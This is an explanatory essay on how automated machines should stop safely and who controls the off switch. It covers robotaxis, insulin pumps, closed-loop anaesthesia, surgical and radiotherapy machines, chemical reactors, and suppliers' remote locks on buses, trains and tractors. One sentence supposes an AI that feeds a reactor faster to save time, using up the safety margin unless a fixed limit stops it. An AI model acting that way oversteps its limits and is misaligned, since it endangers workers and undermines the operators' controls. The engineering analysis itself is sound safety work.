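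How much local control a person should have depends on their role. A passenger on an elevated road mostly needs the car to reach the roadside without outside help, which automatic protection on board should handle. Zhu said the Wuhan cars should ideally have done this. A trained firefighter needs to be able to release the brakes and drive or push the car away. A passer-by probably should not have that power, because it would make the cars easy to steal or push into danger.

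Remote staff are still useful, for example to recall a fleet before a storm. But the car needs a way to get off the road when they don't answer, especially where standing still is dangerous.

### Outages and intruders in other machines

A lost link does much less harm when a machine can keep running on its own controls. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe. The turbines kept generating electricity in automatic mode because their controllers did not need the satellite link. Enercon had to send a technician to reset any faulty turbine, which was expensive but not dangerous.

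Equipment that receives its commands through the cloud can do worse. A failure at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 disrupted many online services, including the one that controls Eight Sleep's heated and cooled mattress covers. Some owners could not change the temperature of their beds. Within days Eight Sleep released a backup mode that sends commands from the phone to the bed over Bluetooth. The stakes were small, but replacing remote control with local control is the right remedy for larger machines too.

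Remote access also gives an intruder the same powers as a supervisor. Viasat found that the KA-SAT attackers had entered through a badly configured remote-access system and then sent commands to the modems over the company's management network. In December 2015, intruders took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also sabotaged the devices that carried commands to some substations, so staff could not close the breakers there from the control room. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, restoring power within hours.

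The Ukrainian distributors recovered quickly because their breakers still had handles and their crews knew how to use them. A fully remote system would have needed repairs before anyone could restore the power. Fleet companies face a similar problem. An intruder could take over the command that lets them halt a dangerous software version in every car, and use it to leave every car wherever it stopped. Onboard protection that is truly separate from the remote link can prevent an intruder from driving a car into somebody, but it can't easily distinguish a malicious stop order from a genuine one.

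### The fleet companies' reply

Fleet companies answer that people should weigh rare outages against everyday safety. At the March hearing, Waymo said its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers covering the same distance. An outage would have to do great harm to cancel a benefit that large, and neither of these came close. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, and the harm San Francisco's officials described was mostly delay.

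The figure is Waymo's own, covers one company in one city, and depends on which human drivers and roads Waymo compares its cars with. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an article on Baidu's quarterly results, says the company reported more than 390 million kilometres of automated driving by 31 October 2026 with an "excellent" safety record, but that word doesn't provide a crash rate.

A crash rate also leaves out some dangers. California has barred Waymo from its freeways since 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" after the company's cars repeatedly entered active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo pointed out that the incidents at one of these sites involved no collisions or injuries. Its count of serious crashes would therefore omit them, as it would the death of a patient whose ambulance spent 40 minutes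 behind a stalled car.

Even so, the reply is a good argument for allowing driverless taxis. If the 88 per cent is roughly right, banning them because of an evening like the one in San Francisco would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. The reply is a much weaker argument against requiring the cars to clear a road without remote help, because a company can add that ability and keep the low crash rate. Adding it would take extra equipment and testing and create some risk of misuse, but the fleet companies' crash figures don't show whether those drawbacks are too great. Like average availability, an average crash rate also gives little weight to the few hours when a city most needs clear roads.

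## Is stopping safe? Medical devices and other machines whose work must continue

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the danger comes from. A packing robot is dangerous because it moves, so stopping it ends the danger. A stalled taxi mostly causes delay, but a ventilator that stops leaves its patient without air. An insulin pump can do harm by delivering too much insulin or too little, so stopping it can either prevent harm or cause it.

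It matters whether a control on a medical device stops the algorithm or the treatment, and the two commands may be only a few taps apart on the same screen. When only the algorithm stops, the device goes on treating the patient at a rate that a person chose. If the treatment stops, the patient gets nothing until somebody restarts the device or gives the drug some other way.

### Two ways to stop an insulin pump

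Insulet's Omnipod 5 is a small insulin pump, called a Pod, that sticks to the skin for up to three days. The dosing algorithm runs in the Pod itself, according to the company's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025). Every five minutes it takes the latest sensor reading and trend, allows for insulin still working in the body, and predicts the wearer's glucose 60 minutes ahead. It delivers a tiny dose, or none, to steer towards a target between 100 and 150 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). If the last reading was below 60 mg/dL, it always withholds insulin. The wearer still has to request a dose for each meal.

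A wrong sensor reading can turn this algorithm against the wearer. Suppose that the wearer's glucose is 110 mg/dL, which is also the target, but the sensor reads 250. Suppose too that one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50. To bring 250 down to 110, the algorithm would aim to deliver an extra

(250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units

Just 1.1 of those units would lower the true level to 55. Insulet warns that a level that low can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death if untreated. The real algorithm limits its delivery rate and sounds an alarm if it spends too long at the maximum with little effect, but insulin accumulates in the meantime. If the sensor instead reads 55 when the true level is 200, the algorithm withholds insulin from somebody who needs it.

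#### Manual mode

Switching to manual mode stops the algorithm. The Pod then delivers the preset background dose regardless of the sensor readings. Insulet tells wearers to switch whenever they think the readings are wrong.

Switching to manual mode is good advice because it ends both the insulin overdose caused by a falsely high reading and the shortage caused by a falsely low one. A parent woken by an alarm can switch without first working out which way the sensor is wrong, and then check the child's glucose with a finger-prick meter, which doesn't depend on the sensor. The child may still need sugar to offset insulin already delivered.

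Wearers also lose fairly little glucose control when they stop the algorithm. In Insulet's main trial, 112 children spent 52.5 per cent of the time in the recommended glucose range on their usual treatment and 68.0 per cent with the Omnipod 5, a difference of nearly four hours a day. For 128 adolescents and adults, the difference was about two hours. The trial had no control group, and usual treatment isn't quite the same as manual mode, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of stopping the algorithm. But most wearers could manage a night without it, as they did before they had it.

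#### Suspension

A night without insulin is far more dangerous. Pumps like this one deliver only rapid-acting insulin, so the body has no slow-acting reserve, and ketoacidosis can develop before morning.

A wearer of the Omnipod 5 can pause insulin only in manual mode, so they must turn off the algorithm first. The pause lasts between half an hour and two hours, but delivery doesn't resume automatically when it ends. The Pod and the app sound reminders every 15 minutes until somebody presses start. The wearer can also set the background dose to zero for up to 12 hours, after which it resumes automatically.

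A robot can safely stay stopped until somebody deliberately restarts it, but a medical device that stays stopped may endanger a sleeping wearer if the reminders don't wake them. Automatic resumption is probably the better default for a treatment, though 12 hours is a long time to wait for it.

Neither command is enough if the pump itself is faulty. In March 2026 Insulet recalled Pods that might have a small tear in their internal tubing, according to Mass General Brigham Health Plan's *Omnipod 5 Pods medical device correction* (2026). Insulin could leak inside the Pod instead of reaching the wearer, and manual mode would send its doses through the same torn tube. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Insulin Pump Recall* puts this in the most serious class of recall. The remedy is a new Pod or an injection. If a Pod is delivering too much insulin, the closest equivalent to an emergency stop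 button is to peel it off, which needs no phone or menu.

### What still works when parts of the system fail

#### The phone and the account

Insulin delivery continues when the user walks away from the phone, because the algorithm and the insulin are both in the Pod. The app sends commands directly to the Pod over Bluetooth, without a server, so control is local even though the app runs on a phone. The system doesn't need a constant internet connection, but changing the controller's PIN and sharing readings with a parent who is elsewhere both require internet access.

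Without the phone app or Insulet's own controller, the wearer can't switch modes, pause insulin or request a dose for a meal, and may also miss a warning. According to AONL (2025), an American organisation of nurse leaders, the FDA warned patients in February 2025 about reports that phones had failed to deliver alerts from diabetes devices, or had delivered them without users hearing them. Some of these cases may have contributed to serious harm, including deaths.

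A phone can also stop an insulin pump that can run without it. In 2024 the pump maker Tandem Diabetes Care recalled an app that kept crashing and relaunching. The extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery, and the pump could then shut down, according to a press report reproduced in Techyes' *Fda recall tandem diabetes care insulin pump mobile app*.

#### The sensor

If the Omnipod 5 gets no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it enters a state called "Limited", in which it delivers insulin at the manual background rate or the rate its algorithm has learned for that wearer, whichever is lower. If the algorithm had already paused insulin when the signal disappeared at 2 a.m., the Pod enters the Limited state at 2.20 but keeps the insulin off until 3.00. It then resumes at the lower rate and sounds an alarm. The lower rate makes sense when nobody knows the wearer's glucose, since low glucose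 usually does harm faster than high glucose.

US rules, reproduced in Innolitics' *SmartAdjust technology*, a page on the Omnipod 5's algorithm, require a maker to show that safe therapy continues when devices lose contact with each other and when they regain it. The maker must also show that the system properly handles and logs a blockage or a command that occurs while they are out of contact.

Two recalls show how this can go wrong. The iLet, a pump from Beta Bionics, could enter its fallback when it didn't need to. A software fault could delay readings from one type of sensor and trigger the fallback, according to an FDA recall record. The pump then gave only background doses and the meal doses that the wearer requested. It no longer corrected high glucose, or cut insulin when glucose was low, unless the wearer entered a reading by hand. Tandem's pumps had roughly the opposite problem,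 because their software could continue with a bad estimate. After a gap in the data with a reading above 255 mg/dL at either end, it could misjudge the trend and deliver too much or too little insulin, according to another FDA record.

The iLet's fallback is reasonable for a wearer who knows it is active and checks their glucose by hand, but much less safe for one who believes the algorithm is still monitoring for low glucose.

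### Pumps that stop when nothing is wrong

Pumps also stop treatment by themselves, and false stops may do more harm than people pressing the wrong button. On 25 November 2026 Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reported that Tandem was recalling some of its Mobi pumps because they could falsely detect a blockage. The pump then suspends insulin until the wearer acknowledges the alarm and resumes delivery. By 28 October Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. That is a lot of injuries from a protective function, though calculating an injury rate would also require the number of pumps in use.

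Stopping at a real blockage makes sense because, if the pump keeps pushing, pressure builds up in the tube and the wearer may get a surge of insulin when the blockage clears. But the pump could sound the alarm and try a small dose again after a few minutes. After a false alarm, the wearer would then miss a few minutes of insulin instead of a night's supply, and a real blockage would probably trip the detector again. Engineers would have to limit each attempt so that the retries didn't cause a surge.

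The shutdown behind an earlier Mobi recall is harder to defend. The pump has a small motor that vibrates to alert the wearer, and its software checks the current through that motor. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* explains that the software could falsely detect a motor failure. The pump then stopped all insulin delivery and cut its links to the glucose sensor and the app. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by 4 November 2025. A pump is less safe without vibration, but it could have kept delivering the background dose while sounding its audible alarm. A second FDA notice, also titled *Insulin Pump Correction*, describes a similar result in Tandem's t:slim X2 pump, where faulty speaker wiring may stop delivery.

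Some faults call for a person to stop the algorithm. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* describes a defect that could make some Tandem pumps give an unexpected automatic correction dose, which could push the wearer's glucose too low. Turning off automatic dosing would prevent another such dose without stopping the background insulin.

Anyone who can reach an insulin pump's screen may be able to harm the person wearing it. The iLet pump has a limited-access mode that is supposed to lock other people out, but according to the FDA, pressing certain icons could bypass it. A curious child or a malicious acquaintance could then stop the insulin, or cause an overdose by announcing a meal the wearer isn't eating. A lock is harder to design for a pump than for a factory machine, because a parent or school nurse may need to get past it quickly.

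### What regulators ask of closed-loop medical devices

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment in response. Besides insulin pumps, these include some ventilators, anaesthesia machines, and systems that adjust fluids or drugs to control blood pressure. The non-binding guidance relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for such controllers, and recommends following that standard's clauses on fallback, alarms, usability and record-keeping.

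Both documents use the term "fallback mode" for the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops closed-loop control. The FDA gives the example of an automated drug infusion whose sensor comes loose. The device alerts the staff and continues the infusion at a predetermined rate. It should display how much drug the patient has had, how the vital signs have changed and why the mode switched, because the staff need this information to take over.

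The guidance recommends that nothing hinder the user from safely taking over while the device is in fallback mode. Manufacturers should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, then test whether users can do what the fallback requires of them. A process engineer would demand much the same before counting an operator as a layer of protection.

A device won't enter fallback if it fails silently, for example if a sensor reads 250 when the true value is 110. A clinician who notices the error needs to be able to override the device during ordinary automatic operation too, and arguably needs the override more then, since no alarm has sounded.

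Makers should also consider limits that the algorithm can't cross. These can cap the rate of delivery and the total amount delivered, including any drug the body has not yet responded to. An anaesthesia machine that controls oxygen, for instance, should never supply less than 21 per cent oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air.

Some of the FDA's advice on alarms addresses a problem that Bainbridge described in process plants. A controller can keep a patient's blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug while the patient bleeds internally. The pressure alarm stays silent because the pressure is normal. The FDA therefore recommends displaying current and past doses, with alarms where necessary, and warning the user when the device has been at its maximum for longer than expected.

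The 2023 guidance contains little specific to machine learning. Under it, makers should describe the model and its training, and show that the patients in the data resemble those the device will treat. The FDA has since issued final guidance on approving planned changes to a model in advance (December 2024) and draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life (January 2025). In June 2025 EU authorities issued joint guidance on how the AI Act fits with medical-device law. These later documents cover AI in devices of every kind, many of which only analyse images, so the 2023 guidance is still more useful for designing a drug pump's fallback.

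### What the anaesthesia trials measured

Trials suggest that closed-loop anaesthesia can keep patients in the intended range at least as well as an anaesthetist adjusting the drugs by hand. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (2023) randomly assigned surgical patients to automatic or manual control of a sedative, a painkiller and a muscle relaxant. All three effects were adequate for 87 per cent of the time under automatic control and 65 per cent under manual control.

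The difference was smaller in *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* (2024), a trial with 120 children. The bispectral index is a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from brain activity. Children were in the target range of 40 to 60 for 80 per cent of the time with the automatic system and 74 per cent with manual control.

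Both comparisons probably make the algorithm look somewhat better than it is. It acts on the same kind of measurement that the researchers use to score it, while an anaesthetist also watches the blood pressure, the surgeon and any blood loss. Time in range also doesn't show how often or why an anaesthetist stepped in.

Counts of human actions are more common for ventilators. In a 2018 randomised trial in intensive care, Arnal and colleagues found that staff made roughly half as many manual changes to the settings with an automated mode as with conventional ventilation. This saved staff work, but changing a setting isn't the same as intervening to protect a patient from the algorithm. To judge an override, one would want to know how many interventions followed a sensor error, how many followed a change in the patient such as bleeding, and how many were unnecessary. The FDA recommends that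 makers consider logging clinicians' interventions and every change of mode, so some companies may already have much of this information.

### Three other medical stops

#### A surgical robot

Most surgical robots move only as the surgeon directs. The surgeon moves handles at a console, and instruments inside the patient copy the movements. The surgeon or a colleague can press an emergency stop, which freezes the instruments in place. The anaesthesia machine and ventilator are separate and keep running.

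A surgical robot that freezes during an operation is safe for only a short time, because an instrument's jaw may be gripping tissue and the patient is still open or full of gas. On the widely used da Vinci robot, bedside staff can open a jaw by hand with a small wrench, remove the instruments and wheel the robot away. The surgeon then continues with hand-held instruments or makes a larger incision.

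The order of these steps matters. If the jaw is closed on a bleeding vessel, opening it restarts the bleeding, so the surgeon may want another clamp ready first. Moving the operating table while the instruments are still inside the patient can tear tissue. The team therefore needs to agree beforehand who does what, and to have instruments for open surgery within reach. An accidental press of the button is more likely than misuse by an outsider, who would have to get into the operating theatre. An accidental press causes some delay, but the surgeon can usually restart the robot and continue.

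#### A radiotherapy beam

A modern radiotherapy machine makes its beam electrically, so the radiation ends almost at once when the beam is switched off. Staff operate the machine from outside a shielded room and watch the patient on camera. They can press a beam-off control, and opening the treatment-room door also stops the beam. The patient can usually only wave or call out, so staff need the camera and intercom to know when a patient wants the beam stopped. Both were out of action during a Therac-25 accident in Tyler.

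Stopping the beam leaves the treatment unfinished, but the machine records how much of the dose it has delivered, so staff can give the rest later. A delay of a few minutes does no harm, though repeated gaps of days can, because some tumours regrow between sessions. A larger emergency-off button also cuts the machine's power. That may be necessary in a fire, but it can leave the patient on a raised couch whose motors no longer work. Stopping the beam without permission wastes time more than it endangers the patient, so it's reasonable to put these buttons where any member of staff can reach them.

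Treatments that use a radioactive source are different because the source can't be switched off. To stop the treatment, the machine has to pull the source back into a shielded container. At a clinic in Indiana, Pennsylvania, in November 1992, a source broke off its wire inside a patient. A radiation alarm on the wall flashed, but the machine's console indicated that the source was safely stored. The staff believed the console and didn't check with a portable radiation meter, which would have revealed the mistake in seconds. The patient returned to a nursing home with the source still inside and died five days after the treatment.

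#### An implanted defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and gives a shock when it detects a dangerous one. It can mistake a harmless rhythm, or signals from a broken wire, for a dangerous rhythm and shock a conscious patient repeatedly. On most models, holding a strong magnet over the device suspends the shocks. If the device also works as a pacemaker, pacing normally continues. When the magnet is removed, the defibrillator resumes monitoring for dangerous rhythms.

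The magnet is an unusually good stop mechanism. It needs no password, phone or supplier, which will matter to a patient if the implant's manufacturer goes out of business. An ambulance crew can use it within seconds. It suspends only the function that is causing harm, and that function resumes automatically if the person holding the magnet walks away.

While a magnet is stopping an implanted defibrillator from delivering shocks, the patient may develop a rhythm that needs one, so somebody should have an external defibrillator ready. Models respond differently to magnets, and clinicians can program some of them to ignore magnets.

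Anyone with a suitable magnet can use this control, even by accident. In 2021 cardiologists at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit found that an iPhone 12 held against a patient's chest suspended the patient's defibrillator. The FDA advises people to keep such phones at least six inches from an implant. A malicious person would have to hold the magnet within centimetres of the patient's chest until a dangerous rhythm happened to occur. That risk is small compared with the benefit of a stop that any emergency crew can use.

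### A taxi that moved after it had stopped

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, a manoeuvre that *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes was designed by engineers to make it safer. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor scrape in a busy lane. But according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software had lost track of the pedestrian after the other car hit her. By the time the car began to pull over, the software had also discarded the evidence that it had just run over someone.

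A stop button would have done little for the pedestrian dragged by the Cruise robotaxi, because the car had already stopped and set off again almost at once. Remote staff could not have intervened in time either. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* notes that Cruise's remote assistants seem to have known about the dragging essentially immediately, but it was already under way. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that the car could have waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them stationary after this kind of collision.

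This seems to conflict with the experience in San Francisco and Wuhan, where cars that stood still and waited for help caused the trouble. The cases differ in what the car might do by moving. At a dark traffic light, a car with working sensors can see whether the junction is clear. After hitting a person, it may have no sensor that can see under its own floor. If p is the chance that somebody is trapped, L the harm from moving and d the cost of waiting, the car should wait whenever

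p × L > d

Blocking traffic for a few minutes does little harm, so even a one per cent chance of dragging somebody justifies waiting. Waiting is harder to justify if the car is on fire or on a railway line.

### A chemical reactor

In some chemical reactors the ingredients release heat as they react, and cold water running through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. Cutting the power to everything stops the cooling pump and the stirrer, but the ingredients already in the vessel go on reacting. With no cooling at all, the temperature rises by

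ΔT = Q / (mc)

where Q is the heat that the unreacted ingredients can still release, m the mass of the contents and c the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. Take 2,000 kilograms of liquid with c at 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. If the unreacted ingredients can still release 400,000 kilojoules, the temperature rises by 100 degrees. The reaction also speeds up as it gets hotter, so most of that rise may come in a rush, and the liquid may boil or break down into gas and burst the vessel.

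In December 2007, T2 Laboratories, a chemical company in Jacksonville, Florida, lost control of a chemical reaction that needed cooling when the cooling system failed and there was no backup. The explosion killed four people. A stop button that cut power to the cooling system could have had the same result.

The emergency command for this reactor should close the feed valve and keep the cooling and stirring running, with backup power available. If an AI sets the feed rate, switching off the AI alone should also close the feed or return it to a slow fixed rate that the cooling can handle. A worker whose sleeve catches in the stirrer still needs a button that stops it. That button should also close the feed automatically, because ingredients that build up unmixed can react all at once when the stirrer restarts.

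Designers can also make the stop itself less dangerous. If the plant adds one ingredient slowly, so that only a tenth as much is waiting to react at any time, the worst temperature rise in the example falls from 100 degrees to 10. The plant could then survive a complete loss of power, though each batch would take longer. An AI that fed the reactor faster to save time would use up this margin unless a fixed limit prevented it.

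For most of the machines in the table below, the safe state is something other than switching everything off.

| Machine | Safe state | Fallback | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing robot | Standing still | Separate stop circuit and brakes | Anyone beside it |
| Sewage pumping station | Pumps running on fixed levels | PLC, then float switches or manual control | Technician on site |
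| Chemical reactor | Feed off, cooling and stirring on | Automatic shutdown with backup power | Plant operator |
| Driverless taxi | Stopped out of traffic, or where it is if it has hit a person | Backup system that brings the car to rest | Passenger, by request; fleet company staff; emergency crew, if the car has manual controls |
| Insulin pump | Fixed background dose | Manual mode, then a new pump or injections | Wearer or parent |
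| Closed-loop anaesthesia | Drugs at a known rate, with an anaesthetist watching | Manual dosing | Anaesthetist |
| Surgical robot | Instruments still, then safely out of the patient | Hand-held instruments or open surgery | Surgeon or bedside staff |
| Radiotherapy machine with an electrical beam | Beam off | Rest of the dose later | Treatment staff, or anyone who opens the door |
| Implanted defibrillator giving false shocks | Shocks suspended, pacing on | External defibrillator | Anyone with a suitable magnet |

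## Who controls the switch: owners, users and suppliers

The person who should be able to stop or restart a machine may find that only its supplier has a working password. Whoever holds the passwords, software keys and spare parts has practical control, even if contracts and receipts show that someone else owns the machine. For example, a water utility can own every pump in its station but need a supplier's help to run them.

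Four questions show who has practical control:

- **Who holds the credentials?** Whoever has the only administrator account can lock everybody else out.
- **Who signs the updates?** A supplier normally signs each update with a secret digital key, and the machine installs only software whose signature checks out. This keeps an intruder's software off the machine, along with any correction the owner has written.
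- **Who can disable a function?** It may be the supplier, the owner, the dealer who sold the machine, or all of them.
- **Who can restore it?** Anyone with bolt cutters can stop a pump. Getting it running again may take a login, a licence, a part and a copy of the settings.

Buyers tend to ask about disabling and forget about restoring, which matters at least as much for a machine whose work has to continue.

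### How a supplier can stop a customer's machine

The obvious way is a remote command. The other ways don't require anybody to decide to stop that particular machine.

An AI can stop working because its licence expires. Suppose the pumping station's AI checks a licence server once a day and shuts down 72 hours after its last successful check. If the supplier goes bankrupt and the server goes offline at 6 p.m. on Friday, the AI stops between Sunday evening and Monday evening. The pumps keep running only if the PLC returns to fixed levels without needing a licence of its own.

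A supplier can also cut off a customer's access. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email and chat accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the accounts within days. These were office accounts, but a similar suspension could lock an engineer out of a plant's controls.

A forced update can remove a function or make the machine reject a spare part that used to work. A supplier can also shut down the online service that a product needs. In 2016 Nest, a sister company of Google, did this to the Revolv home-automation hub, and hubs that had cost about $300 stopped working. According to the guidance from CISA and its partners, some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. Plant owners could therefore face the same problem.

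### Remote access to Yutong buses

In 2025 the Norwegian public transport company Ruter tested two electric buses in a disused mine in Sandvika, near Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals. Bus-News calls it the "Lion Cage" test. One bus was a new Yutong from China and the other a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands. Both had human drivers in normal service.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, while the VDL bus could not. The Yutong's mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, gave access to the control system for its battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could therefore "in theory" stop the bus or make it inoperable. The cameras had no internet connection.

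Ruter found a way the maker might stop a bus remotely, but it did not report that anyone had used it, in the mine or on the road. The Associated Press headline, *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), therefore overstates the evidence. In the same report, the Danish transport company Movia said the findings showed that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus.

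Yutong denied that it could control or deactivate its European buses from China. It said that the buses' communications unit has no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort functions, displays and diagnostics (electrive, *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway*, 2025). This doesn't fully address Ruter's concern about the battery and power supply, because a bus can't run without power even if its brakes are independent. An engineer could settle the question by trying to cut a parked bus's power over its mobile link while both companies watch, but neither company seems to have published such a test.

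The British dealer, Pelican, gave a more practical reply in routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). The company said buses sold in the UK get updates only in person, after the operator agrees in writing, and that an operator can unplug the SIM card without affecting how the bus drives. The UK transport secretary also said workshops install the updates, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). However, Pelican introduced the in-person procedure only in 2025, and reversing it would be easier than adding a modem to a bus built without one.

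Ruter chose to keep the buses and control their connection to the outside world. The Yutong's critical functions have only one such connection, so Ruter can easily isolate the bus. Ruter is also delaying incoming signals so that it can examine updates before they reach a bus. It warns that this will get harder as manufacturers integrate the systems in later models more closely.

Country of origin is a poor guide to the risk. In September 2026, Movia published a review by the consultancy EY that found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and didn't test a bus, so its review can't resolve the disagreement between Ruter and Yutong. Movia still plans to tighten its security, Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reported that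 month in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*.

### Three other cases

#### Stolen farm machines in Ukraine

In spring 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol and shipped it about 700 miles to Chechnya. When they tried to use it, they found that somebody had locked it remotely. DW reported that they took 27 vehicles, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each.

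The evidence for this shutdown is thin. CTV News' *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* attributes the story to one Ukrainian businessman in the area, and reports differ on who sent the command. The Washington Times (2022) credits the dealership, while *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) credits "unidentified Ukrainians". If the dealership sent it, the machines' owner probably stopped them, using a system the manufacturer had built. The lock may not have lasted, because one source said the Russians had found consultants, presumably to bypass it.

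The writer Cory Doctorow argued on the blog Pluralistic that anyone who can "pressure, hack, or convince" John Deere could disable any of its tractors anywhere, and that Russian hackers might use the same switch against Ukrainian farms. This is plausible, but the Melitopol case doesn't show how easily an outsider could gain access to the switch.

#### Newag's trains

In 2022, several electric trains built by the Polish company Newag would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. The trains belonged to a regional railway in Lower Silesia. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who extracted the software from the trains' computers and got the trains moving again.

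The researchers reported that the program contained deliberate locks. Some versions disabled a train that had stood still for a certain number of days, and some did so only if its GPS position matched that of a rival company's workshop. In others, a replaced component or a particular date triggered the lock. In some versions, an undocumented sequence of button presses in the cab released the lock. The researchers found locks in most of the roughly 30 trains they examined.

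Newag denied putting such locks in its software, suggested that hackers might have altered it, and sued SPS and the researchers. The trains stood idle and ran again once the researchers had cleared the lock, but Newag disputes who wrote the code and why. The locks didn't need a network connection, so removing a SIM card would not have helped.

#### Second Sight's retinal implants

More than 350 blind people received the Argus II, an implant from the American company Second Sight. A camera in the wearer's glasses sends images to a processor on their belt, which passes signals to electrodes on the retina. The company stopped making the implant in 2019 and dismissed most of its staff in 2020, when it was nearly insolvent.

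Nobody switched the implants off. They kept working until a part broke, usually one outside the body, and the wearer then had no supplier for a replacement. One man recovered his sight only because he found a spare processor through other patients. Second Sight said financial difficulties had forced it to cut staff, and that it could offer remote support but not repairs or replacements. The right to repair was of little use to these wearers without a company or workshop that could make the parts.

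### The case for a supplier's stop, and the risks

A supplier with remote access to every machine can withdraw a dangerous version of its software overnight. Without that access, workshops would have to update each machine. England has about 600 Yutong buses, so if workshops could update 20 a day, a correction would take about 30 days to reach them all. That is much too slow for a serious fault in an AI that steers, because passengers would be riding in faulty buses until then. Ordering the owners to park the buses would be quicker, but passengers would lose their service.

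Deterring theft is another good reason, as the Melitopol story suggests. Makers of vehicles and medical devices also have a legal duty to correct dangerous products, which they will struggle to do if they cannot reach or find their machines.

But a supplier can also use its switch to put pressure on a customer in a dispute. The New York Times reported in 2014 that a mother in Las Vegas could not start her van to take a feverish child to hospital because her lender had disabled it over a late payment. CISA and its partners also warn plant owners that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government, even against the customer's interests. In its consultation paper on buying buses, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) considers a direct Chinese cyberattack on Chinese vehicle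 brands unlikely. But it thinks the risk would grow in a political or trade crisis, and that a supplier could also halt buses by withholding parts or service.

Mistakes and break-ins can happen without any motive on the supplier's part. An employee can enter the wrong serial number, or an intruder can steal the account that sends the commands, as happened with Viasat's modems. Insolvency, unlike a mistake or break-in, removes the people who could fix the problem.

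Buying buses from several suppliers makes a city less likely to lose its whole fleet at once. If each supplier has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an event that stops all its buses, a city with one supplier has the same chance of losing its whole fleet. If the city buys half its buses from each of two independent suppliers, the chance of losing both halves in the same year falls to 1 in 10,000, though the chance of losing at least one half rises to about 1 in 50. The average loss stays the same, but a city that loses only half its buses can probably still evacuate a hospital.

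The two suppliers also have to be independent in practice. During Ruter's project, experts found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that serves Yutong and other clients. The platform's provider has since fixed them, but two bus makers that used the same platform could have failed together. Samferdselsdepartementet estimates that by 2033, without new measures, about 60 per cent of Norway's buses will come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. It proposes advising counties to spread their purchases across makers and countries, which can raise costs. Movia estimates, according to EconoTimes, that choosing European-made electric buses over Chinese ones would cost it an extra 13 million to 26 million kroner a year.

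### What a supplier's stop should leave alone

A supplier may have good reason to stop a machine, but not to prevent a person beside it from stopping it. The emergency stop should work on a stolen tractor, a robot that has not been paid for and a machine whose licence has expired. EU machinery rules already prohibit one control position from disabling the stop control at another.

Restarting is harder. A supplier that has withdrawn a dangerous AI model needs to be able to keep that model off, or the first impatient customer will switch it on again. But it doesn't need to keep the pumps off. A reasonable rule would be:

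AI runs only if the supplier permits it AND the owner permits it

fallback runs if the owner permits it

Under this rule, either party can switch off the AI, and neither can force the other to use it. The owner alone decides whether the machine runs without the AI, subject to the machine's safety functions. At the pumping station, the supplier could withdraw its forecasting model during a storm, and the PLC would keep pumping at fixed levels.

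The rule needs exceptions. A thief shouldn't be able to use the fallback, so an anti-theft lock has to block it too, preferably at the next start-up rather than while the machine is moving. If the hardware itself is dangerous, as with a cracked brake, switching from AI to fixed logic doesn't make the machine safer. An inspector or regulator should then be able to order the owner to keep the machine off, because the owner can appeal against an official order but may have no quick way to challenge a supplier's command. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no manual fallback, so the taxi has to reach a safe place before the supplier's stop takes full effect.

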